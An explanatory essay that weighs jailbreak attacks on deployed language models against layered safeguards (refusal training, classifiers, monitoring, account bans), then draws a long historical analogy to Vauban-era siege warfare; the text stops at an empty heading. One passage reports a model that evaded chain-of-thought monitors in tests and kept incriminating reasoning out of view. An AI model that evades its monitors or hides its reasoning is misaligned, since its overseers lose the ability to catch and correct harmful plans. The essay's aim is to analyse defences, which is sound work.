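# Does methodical adaptive attack always outpace static defenses of deployed language models?

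## What the question means

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to act as an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models. The strongest ones contain enough knowledge of chemistry, biology and computer security to help someone do serious damage, so developers add safeguards, meaning everything used to stop misuse of a deployed model. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block.

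Researchers and hobbyists have found jailbreaks for almost every well-known model, and developers have responded by adding safeguards. Whether attackers inevitably stay ahead depends on the kind of defense they face, the resources they have, and what counts as success.

### How a developer protects a model

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, so the model itself learns when to refuse. This works most of the time but sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company rates as critically capable at hacking, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

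Developers place classifiers around the model, which are smaller automated systems that block text that looks dangerous. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports an experiment that illustrates the problem with relying on the input alone. In the first design, a classifier selected which requests were risky enough to need protection. It labeled 116 of 300 harmful test requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks. The researchers then protected every request and added a second check, in which the model rereads its own answer in a fresh context without the attacker's text.

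Text filters also miss requests written in code or cipher, and harmful purposes spread thinly over a long conversation. Some classifiers therefore read the model's internal signals, the numbers its network computes as it runs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that these classifiers are often harder to fool because they track how the model represents the request's meaning, not just its wording.

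Before they answer, most current models write out a chain of thought, which the user normally does not see. A monitor can read this text too, and may catch a plan to comply with a harmful request even when the final answer is disguised. It is unclear how long this will keep working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and less often puts incriminating material there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Those tests concerned sabotage by the model, not jailbreaks by users, but monitoring for either depends on legible reasoning.

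The remaining layers deal with the person behind the request. Developers run slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that these can outperform the live ones because no user is waiting for the result. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated review of suspicious activity, human review where needed, and suspension of accounts for misuse. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its live classifiers, so an attacker could also avoid them by stealing such a customer's credentials.

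In what engineers call defense in depth, an attack must pass every layer of defense to succeed. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, one attack in a thousand would get through. Many more would get through if the layers tended to miss the same attacks.

Every layer can also produce false positives, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. Developers accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary is then still among harmless requests and gains almost nothing, but the same setting blocks some programmers' ordinary debugging questions.

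### Kinds of defense, kinds of attack

A static defense does not change in response to attacks, while a maintained defense has an owner who watches for attacks and repairs or retrains it. The same classifier can therefore be static in a laboratory test and maintained in a commercial product. When Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but produced more false positives in routine coding. Anthropic's 2025 plan allowed one to ten days for most such adjustments, and weeks or months for attacks that expose a deeper flaw. The plan also included contractors who watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and bounties of up to $26,000 for outsiders who report serious ones.

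Open-weight models are the extreme case because anyone can download their parameters. The developer cannot repair copies already released, and anyone who has a copy can remove the refusal training entirely.

Attacks divide similarly into fixed and adaptive. An attacker prepares a fixed attack in advance and never revises it against the target. An adaptive attack is aimed at a particular defense, and the attacker revises it based on how that defense responds. Timm and colleagues, who call fixed attacks "static", count an attack as fixed even if another AI system rewrote it, provided that system never saw the target's reply. They tested only fixed attacks, because searching against a live target requires far more resources. Fixed tests are easier for a model to pass, and they warn that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to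 stall. OpenAI tested Astra with both a set of fixed prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models and automated attackers that could read each answer and change their approach over several turns.

Jailbreaks differ in breadth as well. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behavior, while a universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain (FAR.AI sets the bar at more than 75% of them). Breadth matters because Anthropic expects that a would-be weapon builder would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that yields only one would be little help. A single answer can matter more in cybersecurity. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks scores breadth separately from the capability gained, and it allows a higher rating for a narrow jailbreak if a single output is bad enough, such as a previously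 unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. These two rates can differ greatly.

Suppose an attack on a particular request has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for a single attempt, 63% for 100, 95% for 300 and just over 99% for 500. Two researchers could therefore accurately report success rates of 1% and 99% for the same attack on the same model, depending on how many attempts they allowed.

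Suppose instead that the attack always works on one request in a hundred and never on the other ninety-nine. The success rate is again 1%, but repeating the attack on the same request doesn't change the result.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Resending the same prompt to a classifier that always returns the same result achieves nothing, so the true chance of success is lower than the formula gives. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance above the formula's figure. Account bans reduce n. In the example, an attacker who is banned after 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban, and then needs another account to continue.

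In 2025 OpenAI reported that a monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models had blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the company acknowledged that this figure did not account for users who try again with different wording. If each rewording had an independent 1.3% chance of passing the monitor, 100 of them would give a 73% chance that at least one reached the model, which might still refuse. For Astra's adaptive tests, OpenAI used a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed.

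### Three senses of "outpace"

In the weakest sense, attack outpaces defense whenever a working attack exists. In a more demanding sense, it does so only if an attacker with a given amount of money, time and skill can find one. In the most literal sense, attack outpaces defense if, over time, finding a working jailbreak takes less time or money relative to defending.

The answer to the question of existence can be yes while the answer to the other two is no. Xander Davies is a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that regularly attacks new models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he reported that the team had broken every model it had tried. He also said that of two models released six months apart, the earlier took about 10 minutes to break and the later more than seven hours. An attacker with one hour would have broken the earlier model but, on that evidence,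 not the later one.

Davies himself said the comparison is rough. The team spent the 10 minutes reusing a public attack it already knew against the earlier model, whereas the seven hours presumably include some time spent discovering new attacks. He also expected attackers to grow more sophisticated, as his own team had each time the defenders made progress.

The budget an attacker needs also differs between models released at about the same time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one by their method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. Whether an attacker with $1,000 can succeed by this method therefore depends on the model. These costs are for fixed attacks only and for an attacker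 who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a real criminal would pay.

Developers tend to concede that successful attacks exist but dispute stronger claims. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and claims only that its classifiers make successful ones take a great deal of effort to produce.

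### The balance as a ratio

Scholars of war call the relation between these costs the offense-defense balance. Critics long complained that nobody had defined it properly or could measure it. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the ratio of what the attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent on the forces deployed to hold it. More recently, Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, draw on this definition to judge whether drones favor Taiwan's defenders, and conclude that they do only under certain conditions, including cheap procurement.

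For language models, the balance is what an attacker must spend to succeed divided by what the defender spends to prevent it. A higher ratio favors the defender. Developers can use this ratio to tell good defenses from bad ones and to judge whether the last year's work was worth the money. They can't do either by asking only whether a defense can be broken, because nearly every defense can be.

It also guards against an easy mistake with figures like the Institute's, which is to assume that the defender is gaining ground whenever a model takes longer to break. Suppose breaking a model takes 10 hours one year and 40 the next, while the developer's effort rises from 1,000 hours to 8,000. The model takes four times as long to break, but the ratio of attack time to developer effort has halved, from 0.01 to 0.005, so the defender is losing ground even though it is safer than before.

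The numerator, what the attacker spends, is by far the easier part to measure, since a red team (people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) can record its hours and bills. Defenders disclose less. Anthropic has said that it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, and OpenAI has said that its new monitoring of Astra came at "significant compute cost", but neither gave an amount. False positives also belong in the denominator and are even harder to price. There is also more than one attacker. A jailbreak that takes one person weeks to find may take the next person no effort once it is public, while a single fix protects against everyone who would have used it.

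Fortress warfare in early modern Europe may be a useful comparison. Attackers studied expensive, fixed fortifications and developed a repeatable method for taking them, associated with the French engineer Vauban, and historians can count how long the sieges lasted and how they ended. The comparison may fail in an important way, because a developer can repair a classifier in days, while no governor could rebuild a bastion under fire. The evidence about language models consists of mathematical results, controlled experiments, attacks on commercial safeguards with recorded times and costs, and the track record of models in public use.

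## How siege attack became methodical, and how often it worked

Medieval builders made castle walls tall and fairly thin, because they mostly worried about men with ladders. Height became a liability once gunners had metal cannonballs, which came into general use from about 1450, according to *Considérations autour de la guerre de siège*, an essay by the Musée du génie, the French army engineers' museum. A tall wall was easy to hit from far off, and masonry could not withstand the bombardment.

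Italian engineers developed the replacement, the bastioned fortress or trace italienne, in the decades around 1500, and it then spread north. It comes close to a pure static defense, since most of its strength lay in angles and slopes that an engineer had chosen years before anyone attacked.

### Low walls and crossing fire

Anyone approaching such a town first reached the glacis, a long bare slope of earth that rose gently toward the walls and hid most of them from distant guns. Just behind its crest ran the covered way, a ledge where infantry could stand behind a palisade, shielded by the top of the slope. Next came a wide ditch, which some towns could flood. Engineers called its outer side the counterscarp and its inner side the scarp. Above the scarp stood the rampart, a thick bank of earth with a parapet along the top. *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century*, a history of European siege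 warfare, gives this as the basic model. Many places also had outworks, smaller defenses in front of the main wall, and some had a citadel, a separate stronghold where the garrison could go on fighting after the town fell.

Earth absorbed cannonballs that would have shattered stone. The rampart sat low behind the glacis, so distant gunners could not see its base, which they had to hit to bring it down.

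The bastions defended against attackers who got close. A defender on a straight wall cannot shoot a man at its foot without leaning out, and a round tower leaves a patch in front of it, called dead ground, that defenders on neighboring towers cannot hit. A bastion is a pointed platform that juts out from the wall. Its two long faces meet at the point, and two short flanks connect them to the curtain, the stretch of wall between bastions. Guns in each flank fired along the curtain and across the face of the neighboring bastion, leaving no dead ground. They also fired down the length of any line of men crossing the ditch. This fire, called enfilade, was deadly because one ball could hit many men.

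In 1687 the French engineer Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban designed the fortifications of Landau, on the route between the Rhine valley and Alsace, with locks that let the garrison flood the ground on most sides (Clare, 2010, *Attack and Defense at the 1704 Siege of Landau*). Attackers would have to come from the drier south, so he made the southern defenses the strongest.

### Vauban's attack, step by step

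Fire across the bare glacis forced besiegers to dig, and they had been digging for well over a century before Vauban (1633–1707) made it a standard procedure. He directed at least 48 sieges for Louis XIV of France and wrote instructions for the attack in 1672 and a longer set in 1704. Ostwald, in *Vauban under Siege* (2007), presents him as continuing a hundred years of work by engineers who wanted more efficient sieges, so the method was less his own invention than his reputation suggests.

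A siege began with the investment, in which cavalry surrounded the town and closed the roads. The army then dug in, often behind two rings of earthworks. The inner ring, the line of contravallation, kept the garrison from breaking out, and the outer ring, the line of circumvallation, held off any relief army. The defenders now had only the food, powder and men already inside. The commander and his chief engineer rode around the town looking for its weakest sector. The besieger could mass his guns against that sector, while the fortress designer had had to spread walls and guns around the whole circuit.

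Laborers then worked at night, several hundred yards out, to dig a long trench roughly parallel to the front they meant to attack. Vauban thought the besieger's first cannon could stand up to 600 yards away, though he preferred them closer than 400. Men below ground level were safe from most direct fire, so the glacis lost much of its value as a killing ground.

From this first parallel, soldiers called sappers dug narrow trenches, or saps, toward the fortress. A straight sap would have been easy to enfilade, so they dug in zigzags and aimed each leg to pass wide of the nearest work. Since the bastions could not move, an engineer with an accurate plan of the fortress could work out in advance which angles were safe. He usually ran three such approaches, one toward the point of each of two neighboring bastions and one toward the outwork between them, because relatively few of the defenders'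 guns could fire straight out from a point.

Only a few men could work at the head of a sap, so a sortie, a sudden raid by the garrison, could kill them and fill in days of digging. Vauban therefore stopped partway to dig a second parallel, then a third near the foot of the glacis, and filled them with infantry who could drive a sortie back. According to the history magazine HistoryNet, he first used all three at Maastricht in 1673, expanding on an Ottoman practice. The parallels also had room for more muskets and guns than the defenders could bring to bear on that side.

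EBSCO's biography of Vauban describes three jobs for the guns. Mortars lobbed bombs over the parapet, heavy cannon made the breach, and a third set of batteries fired to ricochet. The ricochet gunners used a reduced powder charge so that the ball just cleared the end of a rampart and bounced along behind the parapet, smashing gun carriages. This worked best from a spot in line with the face of a bastion, because the long straight faces that gave defenders clear fields of fire also left the ball an unobstructed path. *Sebastien Le Prestre de Vauban*, an older encyclopedia entry, reports that Vauban used ricochet fire effectively at Philippsburg in 1688 but made it his principal weapon only at Ath in 1697, because jealous artillery officers had held him back.

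Taking the covered way was usually the hardest fight. In Vauban's version, the sappers dug their way up the glacis until they were within grenade-throwing distance of the covered way's outer angles. A small party of grenadiers rushed the angles and more men followed in stages, while a larger body stood within musket range to beat off counterattacks. The besiegers then dug along the crest, where they could finally see the foot of the rampart. Hiding the wall had only delayed them, and they could now bring up the breaching guns and fire at it from across the ditch.

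The last steps were the breach and the capitulation. Besiegers called a breach practicable once it was wide enough for assault parties to enter. Under the customs of war, a garrison that surrendered then could usually negotiate terms, and the best terms let it march out with its weapons. If it fought on and lost, the victors could kill the soldiers and sack the town. Many governors surrendered earlier. According to *Coehoorn’s New Method at Namur, 1695*, a study of siegecraft in the 1690s, a prudent governor surrendered once the enemy held the covered way.

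### The famous timetable

Vauban supposedly knew how long a siege would take. HistoryNet gives his figure for a model siege as 48 days, while *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century* gives 41. Some contemporaries treated the number as a law. Frederick the Great of Prussia compared siegecraft to a carpenter's or clockmaker's trade and thought it had "infallible rules."

Vauban seems to have meant the estimate only as a rough guide to supplies, so that a governor would know how much food and powder to store. The order of topics in his manuscript treatise on defending fortresses, *Traitté de la deffense des places*, fits this reading. The section on estimating a siege's length comes just before those on the size of the garrison and the munitions it needs. A planner stocking a fortress has reason to assume that the defenders will hold out through every stage.

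Two sieges in 1689 show roughly how long it took to dig trenches up to a fortress. At Bonn, German and Dutch trenches advanced about 150 paces a night at first, then 100, then 50 as the defenders' fire got worse. With two nights at 150 paces, two at 100 and four at 50, besiegers could cover 700 paces, or a little under 600 yards, in eight nights if nothing went wrong. At Mainz, six nights of digging brought the besiegers within 150 paces of the covered way, but the siege lasted 47 days in all.

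Most of a 48-day siege must therefore have come before and after the approach. The besiegers first had to bring up guns, gather materials and dig the outer lines. After the approach, they had to take the covered way, silence or capture the outworks, cross the ditch and batter the wall. A governor could skip these later stages by surrendering early, which is one reason actual sieges ran so far from the schedule in both directions.

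Landau is a good test of the idea that a fortress's geometry determined how long a siege took. The French and their enemies between them captured it three times in three years, in 84 days in 1702, 35 in 1703 and 77 in 1704. The walls were much the same each time. In 1703 the besiegers attacked from north and south at once and captured an important outwork. In 1704 the governor had improved the outworks, had a strong garrison and used sorties and mines aggressively. Autumn rain also flooded the trenches, and the besieging general started without all his guns. Clare stresses the governor's skill but also calls the attack "less than vigorous."

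### Was a besieged town a taken town?

*Sebastien Le Prestre de Vauban*, on the government history site Chemins de mémoire, quotes a French saying that a town Vauban besieged was a captured town and a town he defended was impregnable. The claim about defense is false, since Landau fell repeatedly and Lille, whose citadel was one of his best-known works, fell in 1708. The claim about attack was closer to the truth, at least for well-equipped sieges in general.

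Ostwald's inventory is the best place to test it. It covers the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), in which France and its allies fought a coalition led by Britain, the Dutch Republic and Austria. He counts at least 115 sieges in the Low Countries, northern France, the Rhineland, Italy and the Iberian Peninsula, at least 44 of them in Iberia. He treats blockades and bombardments separately, because starving a town or burning its houses differs from digging up to its walls. Much later work has relied on his table of durations, and Clare recommends it as a guide to how unusual Landau was.

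The Duke of Marlborough, the British commander, conducted 26 sieges in the Low Countries during the war, and all 26 ended in a negotiated surrender. About half of the garrisons that capitulated in Flanders became prisoners of war, which was the worst of the usual terms. In Iberia most sieges also ended in capitulation, sometimes very early, although a few towns fought hard at the breach. Játiva, in the kingdom of Valencia, held out for three weeks in 1707 before troops of Philip V, the French claimant to the Spanish throne, stormed the town and razed it as a warning.

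Longer sieges were riskier for the attacker. Clare names seven from this war that lasted at least 77 days:

| Siege | Days | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|
| Gibraltar, 1704–05 | 249 | Held |
| Verrua, 1704–05 | 152 | Taken |
| Alicante, 1708–09 | 139 | Taken |
| Lille, 1708 | 117 | Taken |
| Turin, 1706 | 96 | Relieved |
| Landau, 1702 | 84 | Taken |
| Landau, 1704 | 77 | Taken |

Five of the seven still fell. Clare chose this small group for the length of their sieges, so five in seven can't be used to estimate the general success rate. But it shows that a garrison could hold out twice as long as Vauban's timetable and lose anyway.

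The sieges of Maastricht, Turin and Lille show how much results varied. At Maastricht in 1673, Vauban had the king's main army and the first complete set of parallels, and the town surrendered 13 days after the trenches opened. The French besieged Turin, the capital of Savoy, for 96 days, but failed when Prince Eugene of Savoy arrived with a relief army and beat them outside the town. Eugene and Marlborough took 117 days to capture Lille and then its citadel from the French. Clare says he counts from the investment, when the town was surrounded, so his figures for Turin and Lille start earlier in the siege than the one for Maastricht. Adding two weeks to Maastricht would more than cover the usual difference, and that siege would still be less than a third as long as either of the others.

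Turin is the most important exception to the saying, because its defenders only had to hold out until someone else could defeat the siege. The same was true in other sieges. In 1695 the French commander in the château of Namur agreed to surrender only if no help had broken through by 5 September.

Resources mattered at least as much as relief. The engineers' museum gives the traditional requirement, going back to antiquity, as between five and eight attackers for each defender. *Coehoorn’s New Method at Namur, 1695* compares six operations by the coalition against Louis XIV in the Nine Years' War (1689–97):

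| Operation | Guns and mortars | Attackers | Defenders | Attackers per defender | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Mainz, 1689 | 131 | 60,000 | 9,000 | 6.7 | Taken |
| Bonn, 1689 | 280 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 7.5 | Taken |
| Limerick, 1690 | 32 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | Failed |
| Huy, 1694 | 83 | 23,800 | 1,500 | 15.9 | Taken |
| Namur, town, 1695 | 150 | 50,000 | 13,000 | 3.8 | Taken |
| Namur, château, 1695 | 210 | 27,000 | 8,000 | 3.4 | Taken |

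Of the six sieges, Limerick had the fewest guns and the fewest attackers per defender, and it was the only one that failed. Irish raiders had intercepted the first convoy of siege guns, and the army ran low on powder and opened only a narrow breach. When about 4,000 men attacked, the leading troops got over the rubble and found new earthworks and three cannon behind it. More than 500 died and another 1,500 were wounded, and William III of England gave up the siege three days later. Six cases can't establish a rule, and the two attacks on Namur succeeded well below the traditional ratio of attackers to defenders. Still, Limerick shows that a working method doesn't help an attacker who lacks the resources to carry it out.

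Fortresses were never completely static. Garrisons made sorties, dug countermines and built new barriers behind a breach. At the château of Namur, French engineers piled up rubble behind the broken wall while the guns were still firing, but the bombardment opened the walls faster than the French could repair them at night.

### Digging or storming

Vauban wanted to use more powder and digging time to save lives. The story goes that at Ypres, when Louis XIV was eager to storm the covered way early, Vauban told him that doing so would gain a day and lose a thousand men. Many officers thought saving time justified such losses. They called their approach "vigor," which in its crudest form meant sending thousands of soldiers across open ground instead of waiting for the saps to reach the enemy.

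Historians often contrast Vauban with Menno van Coehoorn, the Dutch engineer who had defended part of Namur against him in 1692. Coehoorn directed the siege works when the Allies attacked Namur's château in 1695, and he fired about 200 guns, mortars and howitzers together at one section of the defenses. On the first day, 21 August, the French lost 200 men and the Allies seven. The French commander, Marshal Boufflers, then moved everyone he could into underground galleries, and his losses dropped to about 60 a day. He did not surrender, even though the walls were in ruins.

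On 30 August the Allies launched an assault that Vauban called "one of the most foolish acts" in the history of sieges. The plan included sending 3,000 English, Scottish and Anglo-Irish soldiers at the inner defenses from trenches still 700 or 800 paces away. The signal went wrong, the supporting attack started late, and fewer than half of the 3,000 were in place. Across all the attacks, the Allies lost up to 3,000 men in three hours, about a quarter of the storming force. The French admitted to losing 500.

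The casualty figures seem to support him. In the ten days around the start of the bombardment, the Allies lost an average of 30 to 40 men a day in the trenches. At that rate, 75 to 100 more days of digging would have caused 3,000 casualties. The pattern was similar at Mainz, where six nights of sapping caused 206 casualties and the assault on the covered way caused 2,000, partly because some columns marched in the open from a long way off. At Bonn, the saps came within twelve paces of the covered way before 8,000 men attacked, and the assault caused 900 casualties. But the French garrison had shrunk badly by then, so the shorter distance can't fully explain the lower losses.

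But the comparison leaves out the losses and risks of a slow siege. Trench casualties normally rose as the saps got closer. Armies in camp also fell sick, sometimes in greater numbers than the enemy could kill, and used up the food in the surrounding country. At Namur an English minister had warned William that a slow approach would exhaust his fodder and force him to abandon the siege. A relieving army of 120,000 French had also come within striking distance just before the assault. The assault was ugly, but it worked, and the French asked for terms the next morning. The Namur study concludes that the storm, more than Coehoorn's guns, left the garrison too small to hold the perimeter.

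Vauban and Coehoorn were also more alike than the usual contrast implies. Senior English and Dutch officers complained that Coehoorn was too cautious and too squeamish about casualties. According to camp gossip, he preferred a different assault from the one William ordered. Vauban would attack faster if the defenses were weak or the season was ending, and his force took 600 casualties in his third attempt on the covered way at Charleroi in 1693.

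Ostwald compared Vauban's theory with what generals did in the War of the Spanish Succession, and found that officers on both sides rejected the efficient siege in favor of vigorous brute force, often against their engineers' advice. This complicates any claim that fortresses fell to patient method. But the impatient generals objected mainly to the slow final stage. At Mainz and Bonn the attackers dug trenches almost up to the covered way, as Vauban would have done, before they stormed it. The record therefore supports the value of trenches, massed guns and a concentrated attack, but gives much less support to the idea that Vauban's careful last steps were necessary to win. Those steps probably reduced the number of lives lost.

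### What a captured fortress cost

The siege of Lille killed or wounded about 12,000 of the besiegers, more than any other Allied siege of the War of the Spanish Succession. It also took 117 days, more than half of a normal campaigning season, which ran roughly from spring to autumn.

The troops attacking a fortress were often only a small part of the force a siege required. At the château of Namur, 27,000 men conducted the siege while 102,000 guarded against the French relief army. Counting both sides, a quarter of a million soldiers were within two hours' march of the town. While the Allies were busy there, the French burned a third of Brussels and captured two smaller towns, along with 7,000 troops in one of them. Some historians have argued that losing the fortress won Boufflers the campaign, though the loss also damaged Louis XIV's prestige and gave the Allies a success they badly needed.

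Sieges also became more expensive. The French used 76 artillery pieces against Luxembourg in 1684 and 149 against Charleroi in 1693. By the War of the Spanish Succession, the larger sieges normally used up to 300 pieces. Defenders had to spend more too. After the governor of Mainz complained that his supplies had been too small for such a bombardment, the French war minister doubled the gunpowder allowance for fortresses of that kind.

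Sieges also took time that the attackers could have used for something else. In August 1704 Marlborough and Eugene destroyed a French and Bavarian army at Blenheim, and Landau's 77-day defense began less than a month later. According to Clare, that defense shielded the retreating French, tied down Allied troops and kept Eugene from returning to fight rebels in Hungary. It also limited what Marlborough could do with his victory the following year, as did poor cooperation from one of his allies. The historian James Falkner, whose work HistoryNet discusses, similarly thinks the whole line of fortresses on the French frontier was worth its high cost, because it kept slowing the Allies down even after French armies had lost in the field.

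### The sieges nobody attempted

All these figures cover only sieges that a commander chose to begin, and he seldom chose at random. The standard advice, as the engineers' museum summarizes it, was to besiege a place only if holding it would be decisive for the rest of the campaign. Otherwise an army could surround it to cut it off, or leave a force to watch it and move on. A general also had to believe that he could gather enough guns, men and fodder to finish the siege. If he decided that a fortress was too strong and went elsewhere, the fortress had worked, but no list of sieges would include it. The attackers' success rate is therefore probably higher than it would have been against fortresses picked at random.

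There is also some bias in the other direction, because poorly defended towns often fell at once to a surprise attack or to men with ladders, and the count of regular sieges leaves these cases out. The date of capitulation is only a loose measure of when the walls stopped protecting the town, since a governor's decision to surrender depended on his orders, his hope of relief and his fear of a sack. Commanders were rarely executed for giving up too early, but Frederick had one of his tried and put to death after the Austrians surprised the fortress of Glatz in 1760.

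The evidence also comes mostly from a small part of Europe. The Low Countries, northern France and northern Italy had dense networks of fortresses, decent roads and experienced engineers. Farther east, besiegers often lacked the roads and skilled staff that a formal siege required. Frederick talked of infallible rules but had a poor record at sieges. He disliked engineers, often relied on blockade or bombardment, and sometimes gave up.

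## When fortress defenders regained parity, and what the comparison can show

Against Vauban's kind of siege, a fortress could usually only delay the attacker. Parity would mean that even a competent, well-supplied attacker could not count on success, or that success would require such sacrifices that commanders would look for another way. Defenders came close to parity in the mid-nineteenth century, had lost that position by 1914, and partly recovered it at Verdun in 1916.

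### More guns, farther out

Eighteenth-century engineers kept adding outworks to the bastioned fortress but never found a defense against the three parallels. The Marquis de Montalembert, a French officer, thought they were working on the wrong problem, because the besieger won by fitting more guns in his trenches than the ramparts opposite could hold. In *La Fortification perpendiculaire*, which began to appear in 1776, he proposed giving the fortress so much artillery that besiegers could not dig the first parallel.

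He wanted to put the guns in casemates, vaulted masonry chambers stacked several storeys high, where ricochet fire could not reach them. A zigzag wall replaced the bastions and let more guns bear on the ground ahead. Covered galleries called caponiers jutted into the ditch and swept it with fire, as the bastions had done. Small forts with their own batteries stood in front of the main line.

Most French engineers stayed loyal to Vauban. They objected, among other things, that smoke would choke the gunners in a casemate. Montalembert answered with a fort on the Île-d'Aix, off the Atlantic coast, where the gunners could breathe. He had to build it quickly in wood because war with Britain had broken out. Nobody built the great inland fortress he had planned, and tall masonry later proved vulnerable to rifled guns, whose grooved barrels gave them more range and accuracy. In the American Civil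 War, ten of them quickly breached the brick walls of Fort Pulaski in Georgia, while the defenders of Fort Wagner in South Carolina held out for 58 days behind ramparts of sand. Montalembert was right that defenders needed more firepower, but tall masonry did not remain a good way to protect it.

Prussian engineers took up his ideas after 1815. At Koblenz and Cologne they built rings of detached forts several hundred metres in front of the old walls. Each fort had four or five sides and no bastions, and could fire on anyone attacking its neighbors. The engineers made its rear wall strong enough to stop a surprise infantry attack but weak enough for the defenders' artillery to demolish if the enemy captured the fort.

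With a ring of forts, the besieger also had to guard a longer line. An army surrounding a town has to hold a full circle, and every mile added to the radius adds about 6.3 miles to the circumference. The defender had to hold a longer line too, including the gaps between the forts, and this later proved a serious weakness.

No army besieged Koblenz or Cologne while these forts were up to date, so their reputation rests on their design. Rifled artillery soon forced changes. After facing French rifled guns in 1859, the Austrians added a second ring of forts at Verona, about a mile beyond the first. Paris had a bastioned wall 21 miles long, with outlying forts too far apart to support one another. The Prussians surrounded the city in 1870 and bombarded it. Paris held out for more than four months, but the armies the French raised in the provinces failed to break through, and hunger forced the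 city to surrender.

### Sevastopol and Plevna

When British, French and Ottoman troops landed in the Crimea in September 1854, the Russian naval base at Sevastopol had strong batteries facing the sea and very little facing inland. The engineer Eduard Totleben had already reported this to the Russian commander, who suggested that he leave, but Totleben was still there when the allies landed. According to the Victorian Web, he had only a few days for work that needed months, and he accepted at once that he could not make the town impregnable. He had earthworks built quickly and armed them with guns from the fleet, part of which the Russians sank to block the harbor.

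The allies opened fire on 17 October with about 120 guns, against roughly three times as many on the Russian side. Russian fire blew up a French powder magazine and silenced the French batteries. British fire then blew up a magazine in the Malakoff, a redoubt that covered the town, and left a gap in the defenses. The allied infantry did not attack, and the Russians repaired the damage overnight. They continued to make such repairs after bombardments for the next eleven months.

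Totleben also dug rifle pits in front of his lines so that marksmen could shoot at the men digging the allied trenches, and over the winter the Russians built a new redoubt on the Mamelon, a hill in front of the Malakoff. An older encyclopedia entry, *Franz Eduard Ivanovich Count Totleben*, describes this constant improvisation against each new phase of the attack as what made him original. Unlike Vauban, the allies had to dig toward defenses that the defenders kept changing during the siege.

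That account probably owes something to Totleben's own five-volume history of the defense. William Howard Russell, who had reported the war for *The Times*, treated the history as essential reading on the siege and turned his review of it into a book in 1865. As an engineer describing his own success, Totleben would tend to stress engineering. The chief British engineer, John Burgoyne, put more weight on resources: "It is not a fortress we are attacking, but an army deeply entrenched", with, he added, an immense supply of heavy artillery. The allies also never closed the roads north of the town, so fresh troops and supplies kept coming in.

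The allies adapted as well. They built a railway from their port at Balaklava and used it to deliver more than 500 guns. They captured the Mamelon in June 1855, but their first assault on the Malakoff failed on 18 June, and the French lost about 5,000 men. In September they fired 150,000 rounds from 307 guns and inflicted 2,000 to 3,000 casualties a day. About 60,000 men then attacked, and the French took the Malakoff. The Russians abandoned the southern side of the town on 9 September. The defense lasted 327 days, nearly three times as long as the siege of Lille.

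The Russians lost about 102,000 men killed, wounded or dead of disease. Among their French and British opponents, fighting killed roughly 35,000 soldiers and disease killed another 66,000.

Plevna, in what is now Bulgaria, had no permanent fortress. An Ottoman army under Osman Pasha got there just ahead of the Russians in July 1877 and dug in. The Russians and their Romanian allies attacked three times and failed each time:

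| Assault | Attackers | Defenders | Attackers per defender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 July | 6,500 | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| 30 July | 30,000 | 20,000 | 1.5 |
| 11–12 September | 95,000 | 30,000 | 3.2 |

These ratios are all below the traditional requirement of five to eight attackers per defender, so the attackers may have brought too few men. Still, William III took Namur, one of the strongest fortresses in Europe, in 1695 with a ratio of less than four. Osman had only earthworks, but his men had breech-loading rifles, which they could fire quickly without leaving cover, and they used the weeks between assaults to extend their trenches.

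The Russians then sent for Totleben, who advised starving the town instead of assaulting it again. On 24 October a Russian force of about 20,000 men with 56 guns captured Gorni Dubnik, a post on Osman's supply road held by at most 4,500 men with four guns, but lost more than 3,000 men doing so. Osman tried to break out in December, failed, and surrendered after 143 days, having delayed the Russian advance by months. The Russians still reached the outskirts of Constantinople that winter, but Britain had time to send warships, and the city never fell.

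### High explosive, Liège and Antwerp

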